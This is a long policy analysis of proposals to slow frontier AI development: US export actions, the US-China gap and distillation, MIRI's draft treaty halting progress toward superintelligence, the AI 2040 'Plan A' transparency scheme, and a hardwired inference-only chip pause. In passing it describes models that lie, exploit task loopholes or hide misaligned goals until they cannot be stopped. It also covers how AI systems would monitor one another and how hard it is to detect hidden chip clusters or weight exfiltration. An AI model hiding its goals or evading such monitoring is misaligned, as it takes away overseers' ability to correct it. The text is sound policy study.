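The US government has already forced a frontier model offline. In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model available. Anthropic had released the model on a Tuesday, and by Friday nobody could use it, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. The department used its power over exports, which can also cover foreign citizens inside the United States. A similar letter about an unfinished model might stop a company's foreign engineers from working on it, which would disrupt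 training but not prohibit it.

Bills in Congress would give officials more information. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make companies send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill also includes much broader regulation, which IFP leaves aside. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports about internal models that can substantially accelerate AI research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was introduced in May 2025.

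Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that by December, Congress was also considering several bills to restrict China's access to advanced chips. These would slow Chinese developers without restricting American training runs. Some senators have proposed a national moratorium on data centers, which would limit the growth of compute but let companies keep training with the chips they have. IFP considers such bans a poor substitute for pacing, because they would also hold back useful AI.

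### Would China take the lead?

The main objection to domestic limits is that Chinese companies would continue while American ones slowed down. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If Chinese progress did not depend on American progress, a pause of that length would eliminate the lead.

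However, Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of a stronger one. They also read American research, rent American chips abroad, and buy training materials that have become cheaper since American companies first paid for them. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save energy. It estimates that Chinese models are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

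The first figure is based largely on Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before that. An estimate in ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. The headline figures do not seem to include this adjustment.

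ChinaTalk bases the second figure on an estimate by IFP. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and past trends suggest that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch observes. This match is only limited support for the estimate, because anything else that helps Chinese companies, such as more efficient engineering, could also explain the shorter lead.

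ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce, other estimates vary widely, and the answer changes over time. It argues that efficiency probably doesn't explain much, since companies with more compute can run more experiments. It also says the full benefit of drafting is probably somewhat larger than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it. Saif Khan says in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* that the gap could almost double without distillation, but he helped write IFP's recommendations, so his estimate may not be independent.

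ChinaTalk then considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the law limits compute or the use of AI in AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead in this case, but probably not all of it. Each improvement in capability requires several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind by less than that share might suggest. Chinese companies would also have less new American work to copy.

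By IFP's figures, 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, so each halving would mean a delay of roughly 3 months. Under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, a company that now uses 60 percent of its compute to make models more capable could use only 5 percent directly for that purpose, and the group assumes that the safety research would contribute as much as another 5 percent. A cut from 60 to 10 percent would mean a delay of more than 8 months. That is longer than the present US lead over China, so the United States would stay ahead only if Chinese progress also slowed.

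In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies develop models at full speed but test them for longer before release. If drafting is worth six months and companies hold their models back for an extra six, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay the same or even grow. This option is safer for the American lead, but it does not slow capabilities. A company could still use its unreleased models to automate AI research, the danger that most worries the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier".

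Others also think the United States could slow down without falling behind China. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, and that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance seemed close. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China. He argues that it could match Chinese research with a fraction of that compute and use the rest for safety and security. Security matters because American companies cannot yet reliably stop a foreign state from stealing their models, and a single theft could erase a lead gained by racing.

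Events in late 2026 partly tested how much China depends on the United States. American companies made distillation harder, and on November 19 a Commerce Department rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. Rented foreign compute had made up nearly a quarter of China's total, according to IFP figures cited in Mint. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, missed the planned November release of its next flagship model. Its rival Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all foreign compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

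Those reports come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot denies that distillation explains its progress. They suggest that American inputs matter, but they cannot show how much Chinese companies would lose if American research itself slowed. Earlier in the year, Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* had put the gap at only two to three months and noted that it had shrunk while the United States tightened its export controls.

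China's dependence on American hardware may also decline. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train models on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects it to become clear in 2027 whether those chips can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. If they can, Chinese companies will need less American hardware, and the United States will lose more of its lead by slowing down than the 2026 estimates imply.

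## A treaty that halts progress toward superintelligence

A country that slows down alone can do so only while its lead lasts. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, estimate the United States' lead at around six months. They want a halt that covers every country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for such a halt. Two of its four authors, Barnett and Scher, also proposed the "Off Switch" described in the first section.

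The treaty's proponents start from the way developers make AI models. A model's behavior comes from hundreds of billions of internal numbers, called weights, which are set during training rather than written by engineers. Nobody can read the weights well enough to explain why a model made a particular choice or to predict what it will do in a new situation, and nobody can edit them to give a model a chosen goal. The proponents therefore consider alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, far from solved. They point out that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still trick frontier models into giving forbidden answers, and some models lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

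Developers can correct a weak model that misbehaves, but the treaty's proponents think nobody could correct a misaligned superintelligence, because it could permanently take power from humans and would plausibly cause their extinction. They also worry about AI-assisted weapons, mass unemployment and war, but think humanity would probably survive them.

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, calls catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. The draft itself argues from only a 10 percent chance of extinction, and notes that governments act on risks hundreds of times less likely in fields such as nuclear power. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task. These estimates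 are opinions, and there is no record of similar events to check them against.

The halt must be global because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If the United States and China stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A treaty on superintelligence might not survive a single failure, whereas the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived several countries acquiring weapons outside it.

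### Who would run the agreement

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

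This arrangement reflects that no agreement can work without both the United States and China, but it also lets each block action against itself. A short-notice inspection of a suspected secret data center would need the council's consensus, so either country could refuse one on its own territory. A formal finding that either had broken the agreement would apparently need consensus too. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and receive all the technical body's information.

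*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a variant that spreads power more widely. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty's council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten for elected countries. A majority could approve an inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone, but both might be less willing to join.

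### The limits on training

The draft sets these limits on new training:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

For a training run in the middle range, a developer would submit its code and an estimate of the compute, and give the technical body supervised access to the training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying capabilities or behavior. It could also make exceptions to the limits, including the ban, for purposes such as safety testing, self-driving cars and medical technology.

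The ban starts at a low level of training compute, 10²⁴ FLOP. At the chip speed used in the first section, about 130 chips could reach that level in three months, compared with nearly 1,300 for the European Union's threshold. The authors estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model and OpenAI about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit.

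The proposal sets its limit below these models because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous one. It favors limiting capabilities directly in principle, but no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A limit that is too low would block some useful models, while one that is too high could lead to human extinction. The low limit also leaves a margin in case better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. The proposal cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the major naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels.

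MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, including those far above the limit. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop developers from greatly improving these models. Many companies have published their models' weights, so governments cannot recall every copy, but they could still prevent large training runs that build on those weights.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), also set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP but was stricter, because it covered possessing and using models as well as developing them. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was the first to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, so its users would have had to give it up. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have had to show that they followed suitable safeguards. The lower figure is the lowest treaty threshold given in the first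 section, but it is the threshold for regulation rather than for the ban.

Miotti left most of the enforcement for later. Countries would report their own large concentrations of chips, meet every year to review the thresholds, and negotiate in good faith to create an international agency. MIRI's draft allows existing models but specifies the inspections, the treatment of chips and the penalties.

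### Why a limit on training is not enough

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 100 in a little more than four years. A training run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would then produce a model as capable as one that originally took 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips can complete such a run in about a week. Together they cost around $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own a cluster of about that size.

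Officials could lower the threshold every year, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers, which the paper describes as morally undesirable even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An annual review could easily come too late after such a jump.

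The draft therefore also restricts research on new methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, and on better AI chips. The technical body would allow some of this work under monitoring and ban the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Researchers could still develop systems for specific uses, such as drug discovery. Governments would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) called this one of the plan's weak points.

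AI systems that do research make the ban harder to enforce. In August 2025, the treaty's drafters judged that running existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that once models could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control inference, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Anthropic later put the share of development work that Claude "leads" at 26 percent. If that figure is even roughly right, the draft already needs stronger controls on inference than its drafters planned.

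Both the training limits and the research ban depend on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared facility, although large data centers could become declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The proposal treats smaller groups as safe to leave outside the system because 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

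They believe intelligence agencies could find a site with about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and say fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A hidden group of 130 chips, enough to break the ban in three months, would therefore be hard to find.

Monitors would also track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. This is easier because only a few factories make the most advanced chips. Any factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could cap annual production to keep any country from building up the capacity for a breakout, a sudden return to forbidden development.

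### From export controls to military force

Member countries could keep buying and using AI chips under supervision. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join. If a government or company pursued superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.

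As a last resort, Article XII would let a member sabotage a project through hacking, seize its chips, or destroy its data centers by military force. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacking state would publicly explain what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not use the threat as an excuse to change a government or take territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. As precedents, the authors cite Stuxnet, a computer attack on Iran's nuclear program that the United States and Israel reportedly carried out, and the two countries' airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The authors mention force explicitly, which many treaties do not, because they think a clear threat deters better.

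A definition in Article II widens the range of possible targets. Anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever the model is for. This would include a company that secretly trained a translation system with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The proportionality requirement should protect the company from an airstrike, but the member considering the attack would judge proportionality first, and the council would review that judgment only afterward.

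These escalating penalties are most credible against smaller countries. If the United States or China concluded that the other was cheating, the accused country could block a formal finding in the council. The accuser would then have to choose between imposing sanctions, attacking a nuclear power and resuming the race toward superintelligence.

### The costs the authors accept

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would give up beneficial AI capabilities, but they argue that people would keep today's models and could still build specialized ones. This would preserve some of the benefits. Any that depend on more capable general models would be delayed, possibly for decades.

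The paper also concedes that the United States would surrender its lead. In his talk, Scher argued that the lead is worth less than it seems, because a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals but a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. A government that expected its own developers to solve alignment would still believe it was giving up a real advantage.

Inspections could leak commercial and military secrets. Developers could therefore show their data on site, and inspectors could not take storage devices away. Sensitive facilities, including military ones, could have fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring. But Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all information relevant to compliance, unfiltered, so an American company that submitted its training code for approval might in effect be showing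 it to the Chinese government.

A ban would also impose costs on industry and financial markets. Scher notes that the market for ozone-depleting chemicals was worth around $10 billion when governments agreed to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025. Comparing a market's size with a company's stock value exaggerates the difference, but AI companies and their investors would have far more to lose from a ban than the chemical makers did.

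The last drawback is the risk of authoritarian abuse, because governments would gain the power to centralize AI infrastructure, monitor training and track researchers. The paper argues that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. It proposes limiting governments' powers through narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control. The comparison is most persuasive to people who think developers could solve alignment in time, since nobody would control a misaligned system. Those who share MIRI's pessimism have a simpler reason to accept the risk, which is that they expect the alternative to be extinction.

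### Stopping now or waiting for a trigger

A treaty could instead let development continue until inspectors find an unacceptable risk. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, a network of government safety institutes would choose a compute threshold and examine models above it during training. The institutes would look for signs that a model could escape human control, malfunction or help malicious users. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to pause the model's development. The rules would ideally cover military models too, and the United States and China would both have to take part.

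This treaty would slow development much less if powerful AI turned out to be safe, because developers would stop only when the institutes found a problem. It might also be easier to adopt. Scholefield and colleagues expect that people may act only after they see concrete harm, so they want countries to start by requiring companies to report incidents.

The trigger for a halt depends on tests that are still immature. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and the British government's testing institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A model that answers difficult biology questions might still be unable to help a novice make a weapon, so a government might hesitate to stop a valuable project on that evidence. The institutes that run the tests may also lack independence. Some can run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in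 their own countries, so a government's own institute would often decide whether the country's leading companies had to stop.

The proposal is also unclear about what happens when the institutes can't tell whether a model's risk is acceptable. It says they should be convinced that it is, but it requires a pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable. If developers must prove safety and nobody can, the treaty amounts to a ban on everything above the threshold, much like MIRI's. If the institutes must prove danger, development would continue in most cases where the risk is uncertain.

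Scher compares waiting to driving toward a cliff in fog, where the driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is. MIRI adds that a pause becomes harder to enforce after someone has trained a dangerous model, because inspectors must then control its use as well as prevent further training. Delay also gives chips time to spread and governments time to build secret data centers.

How much a missed detection matters depends on whether people can recover from it. Suppose that safety tests detect nine dangerous models out of ten. The institutes can improve their tests and tighten the rules if the tenth causes limited damage, but not if it takes control permanently. MIRI expects a superintelligence to take control permanently, so it wants to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and use a trigger only for smaller runs, which the technical body could pause if a model looks dangerous.

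### Reaching the agreement in stages

MIRI acknowledges that neither government is willing to accept its draft, but says in its summary that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss. MIRI also describes one way to build up to the agreement, which it calls a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

In the first stage, the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. This would build on their 2024 agreement to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. In the second stage, they set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other before major training runs. In the third, they negotiate the limits and test ways to verify them. The ban takes effect only in the fourth stage.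 The world then works on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. In the final stage, superintelligence is developed safely.

This path is more realistic than an immediate ban, but it gives up much of the advantage of acting early. The proposal includes no dates, and large training runs would remain legal during the first three stages. If those stages took three years and algorithms kept improving at the estimated rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be as effective as a run 27 times larger was when the limit was chosen. Negotiators would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²² FLOP to begin the ban at the intended level of capability, and 16 H100s could reach that in about a month.

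## A slowdown with a planned restart: the AI 2040 proposal

MIRI's staged path has no dates and gives little detail on the years between a ban and safe superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026, focuses on those years and describes a slowdown year by year. In it, the US government makes the choices the authors consider best, while other countries follow their own interests. The authors call it a recommendation and not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, said on a Lawfare podcast that many ambitious plans fail when someone works through them in detail, and that writing a scenario forces the authors to do so.

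The authors do not expect governments to adopt Plan A. They put the chance of it or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### The alternatives

Without a deal, the scenario's companies would build superintelligence in 2030. Kokotajlo thinks this would leave too little time for alignment. A capable model with the wrong goals might understand its situation and hide those goals until nobody could stop it, so developers could not rely on tests to find each failure so they could fix it. They might also have to abandon several training runs and start again with a different design. A race could also leave a few companies, or one president, in control of the most powerful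 systems.

A complete pause, which the authors call Plan S, would avoid these dangers for a while. However, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), they believe people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote small parts of the scenario, explains why a long pause would weaken. Arms agreements often collapse. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Inspectors would probably miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and the authors calculate that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let small laboratories train dangerous models. A long pause would also delay any help AI could give against pandemics and other threats.

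Much of this argument depends on the estimate of a decade, which is uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many of its authors had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially unsure.

They also want more capable models because these could help with safety research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade. He thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, working at 100 times human speed, might do it in a few years. MIRI would stop training far below today's frontier, so its plan could not produce such researchers. AI 2040 concedes that Plan S is the better choice if the deal would be stable and if more capable models would add more danger than help. In a discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project said that Plan S might be better overall.

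A government could instead try to protect its lead by sabotaging its rival's projects. Sabotage would conflict with Plan A. It might slow Chinese developers, but American companies would still race one another, and China would have less reason to let American inspectors into its data centers.

### From 2029 to 2040

| Period | What companies may train | Where | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029, for about six months | No new models | Nowhere, though existing models keep running | American and Chinese inspectors |
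| Early 2030s | Models below a ceiling that both countries raise together | Licensed research data centers | Auditors from both countries, and the public through published records |
| From about 2035 | Nothing above the level of top human experts | Licensed research data centers | The same auditors and the public |

As in MIRI's draft, both countries first move nearly all their AI chips to data centers open to inspection and track new chips from the factory. They use sales records to find undeclared chips. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that it will take one or two years to develop.

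In the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek start training again. Each country regulates its own companies, without a world regulator, and everyone can check what the others are doing. The United States and China raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, so neither gains a lead if both comply.

They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when models match the best human experts. AI 2040 argues that people could still keep misaligned systems under control at that level. The models would run in guarded data centers, AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them, and people would review anything suspicious. AI 2040 does not claim that these precautions could contain a superintelligence, so the pause comes before one is built.

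The pause applies only to capability. Companies would still run enormous numbers of expert-level models, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans would still have jobs. Countries would have to cap economic growth at one doubling a year. Séb Krier, a critic of the plan, does not expect even 50 percent growth in 2032. If he is right, the plan's middle years would bring much less change, and its AI researchers might be less useful.

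AI 2040 describes a scenario in which researchers have solved alignment by 2040. Governments then give AI systems final authority over a few critical matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons, and development of superintelligence resumes. The date is a guess. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, so restarting depends on confidence that the systems are aligned. But a pause that lasted long past 2040 would face the same problems as Plan S, because agreements would be failing and secret projects would have had more time to progress.

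### Four principles

Kokotajlo summarizes the plan in four principles. Governments should gain time by preventing a sudden acceleration of AI research. Companies should publish nearly all of that research. Comparable AI should spread to many companies and countries, so that no small group controls it. Progress should be reversible, which in the scenario means the parties destroy their new data centers if the deal fails.

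The principles depend on one another. Slower progress gives weaker developers time to catch up, and they can learn how from published research. If research accelerated sharply, even a small lead could quickly become overwhelming, and publication might come too late to help.

### What companies would publish

Under "total research transparency", as *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls it, there are two kinds of data center. Inference data centers run approved models for customers. Research data centers train new models and run experiments, and several companies share each campus. The companies still own the buildings, but American and Chinese auditors make sure that their activity goes into three databases:

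- A sealed database holds the model weights, some of the training data and a few technical settings. No human can read it directly.
- An internal database holds everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write out as they work. Researchers on the campus can read it.
- A public database records everything that enters or leaves the campus. Anyone can request material from the internal database, and whatever leaves becomes public.

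Anyone could also buy computing time on a campus and experiment on unfinished models with the same access as a company's own researchers.

The weights stay secret because they are the easiest part to misuse. A terrorist group with a finished model could remove its safeguards for much less than it would cost to train a model from published code. To prevent theft, the plan limits the data leaving a research campus to about one megabyte a second, and users bid for a share. At that rate, smuggling out a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take about 23 days using the whole connection. Astral Codex Ten says it would take decades, which would be right for a model several hundred times larger. Finished models must also travel to the inference data centers over a much faster channel, so guards would have to protect the weights there too.

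Companies would keep records when AI systems design robots or chips, or do research that could help someone create a pandemic. They could delete records of ordinary conversations, but only older models would offer customers full privacy. The forum essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* reports that the plan caps fully private use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide and allows up to 100 billion for other uses. The essay warns that governments could see almost everything people do with AI. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives.

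### How openness helps safety and enforcement

At present, outside researchers often have to guess what to ask. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator at METR, which assesses frontier models, describes preparing a report on the risk that companies lose control of their AI. METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, and could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. Companies could redact their answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. When the group could talk to other experts, those experts raised many points the group had not considered.

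If the research were public, evaluators could notice problems they would not have known to ask about. Regulators could consult experts outside the companies they regulate. Many more people could do alignment research on the latest models, which today are mostly available only to company employees.

Openness would also reduce the reward for taking risks. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which helps people notice dangerous plans. A company might gain an advantage from a design whose reasoning people cannot read. But if it had to publish the design, rivals could copy it immediately, so the company would have little reason to give up the safety benefit.

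Rules would also be easier to enforce. A company planning an illegal training run could study how a small team of government auditors works and try to deceive them, but it would have much more trouble predicting every analysis that rivals, academics and members of the public might run on the same records. Rivals would have the expertise to recognize a violation and a motive to report it. Regulators could therefore use broader rules, without trying to define every forbidden technique in advance.

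The authors claim too much when they say openness would also stop companies from secretly training a model to serve them instead of its users. In the discussion of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of them acknowledged that most of the training data would be in the sealed database, so outsiders would have to rely on AI systems to examine it. The weights would also stay sealed, and a reader added that researchers have more techniques for finding hidden behavior in weights than in code and data.

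### The cost in secrets

The authors compare total transparency with two more secretive arrangements. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site and auditors publish partly redacted reports. Under algorithmic security, the researchers and auditors cannot leave the site or communicate with anyone outside. These are the authors' rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak:

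| Arrangement | Share that leaks |
|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% |

Even under total transparency, some progress does not leak, because it comes from large datasets that remain private. Filtered transparency leaks almost half because researchers remember what they learn and take it home. By these estimates, publishing the research adds only 20 percentage points to the leakage. To prevent most leaks, governments would have to confine the researchers, and the public would have to trust the auditors confined with them. AI 2040 notes that its authors are not security experts and invites better estimates. It proposes publication because its authors fear bad regulation more than secret projects.

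With full openness, leading companies would lose some of their most valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose part of its lead over China. AI 2040 expects both the companies and much of the US government to object. It also concedes that companies might avoid safety research that could produce embarrassing results if they could not keep those results private. The METR evaluator supports full openness but expects the world to settle for a weaker system based on outside auditors. That would not necessarily defeat the plan, which AI 2040 says could work with filtered transparency.

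### Would published research help a cheater?

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay by Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought, compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. While the agreement holds, the world accumulates chips and new algorithms. Companies publish each algorithm before governments decide whether it is too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned algorithms almost immediately.

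Destroying the new data centers would remove much of the hardware, but researchers would still know the algorithms. The proposal therefore relies on preventing dangerous discoveries. Companies would have less reason to look for algorithms that they had to share, and governments could ban whole lines of research. A ban works only if it comes early enough. In the scenario, a Chinese company publishes promising results in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. The two governments start arguing about a ban only after researchers around the world have seen the results.

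One participant in the discussion of the scenario wanted to ban the publication of AI research instead. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on the transformer, which Google had published openly. Another replied that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, either could use it in secret. Kokotajlo added that limits on publication would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy would probably slow research more, but fewer people could notice a violation.

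### Are several equal developers safer than one?

"AI 2040" aims for several companies in several countries to have AI of similar capability. Customers could then leave a company that abused its position, and citizens might learn the truth from a foreign model if their government used AI for propaganda. A single developer, or the government that controlled it, would face neither check.

However, Davidson points out that more companies and countries could start a dangerously fast acceleration. If each developer had an independent 2 percent chance of breaking the agreement in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 6 percent with three developers and about 18 percent with ten. Each of the ten would probably have less compute, so a single violation might do less damage and give the others more time to respond. Equality therefore offers the most protection while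 inspections work and no developer can pull ahead quickly, but it could produce a closer race if the agreement collapsed.

The plan also gives considerable power to the governments that run it. A commenter argued that they could keep the inspections but drop the privacy protections. Kokotajlo replied that the other plans carry the same danger, and that Plan A at least gives more countries access to frontier AI and lets the public see more of how companies train it. Krier objected that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. The authors answered that it gives regulators ten more years to experiment, but one reader, who found both sides unreasonable in places, thought this reply avoided Krier's point. The extra time would let regulators correct more mistakes, but they would be working under rules that are very hard to reverse.

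### Would governments agree before a disaster?

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance, somewhat lower than the range in Rodriguez and Cox. The authors also estimate a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

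The AI 2040 proposal predicts that China will agree because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China will see its position that way. It puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. Kokotajlo conceded that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but he thought the United States would then have more. In either case, the country that is ahead has to be persuaded that its lead is not worth the danger.

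The essay also criticizes the plan for not explaining how the two countries would settle disputes. In the plan, when they disagree about the 2031 discovery, the American president and Xi Jinping threaten and shout at each other until Xi accepts a ban. The essay argues that governments would hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy without knowing how they would resolve such a dispute. Kokotajlo replied that even this arrangement would be better than the present one, and that he would welcome a more detailed one. He compared it to American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, when officials coordinated constantly while their countries spied on each other. But those allies were fighting an obvious common enemy, whereas American and Chinese officials might not agree that a new algorithm is dangerous.

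Astral Codex Ten suggests that a crisis could change what governments will accept, and that the group published its plan so that one would be ready. Governments would still need the monitoring equipment, and if they started developing it only after the crisis began, they might go one or two years without a reliable way to check each other's training runs.

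## A pause built into the production of chips

Under Plan A, factories would keep making chips that can train any model, and inspectors would have to monitor how they were used. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions want to change the chips instead. In October 2026 they published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, according to the science magazine Nautilus. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarized the idea in Mint.

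Factories would first stop making chips that can train frontier models, such as the Nvidia chips in today's large data centers. They would instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models efficiently but are of little practical use for training new ones. Owners would retire the old chips as the new ones became plentiful. Until then, inspectors would have to register nearly all the old chips and check that nobody used them to train frontier models. Scientists might still train models at internationally governed sites, which the article calls "scientific preserves", if they declared their work and did it openly.

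The researchers consider only the case where the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is pausing too. Holliday told Nautilus that the United States could pause alone for a while and that this might interest China, but he assumes a ten-year pause would require both countries.

### What training needs that inference does not

Holliday says that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training requires. The way developers train models suggests which operations a chip designer could target.

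To run a model, a chip multiplies the input by the model's weights, layer by layer, until it produces an output. The weights stay the same. To train a model, the chip does the same calculation and then compares the output with the desired one. It works backward through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and then adjusts the weights. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on different data at once, so they must constantly combine their adjustments.

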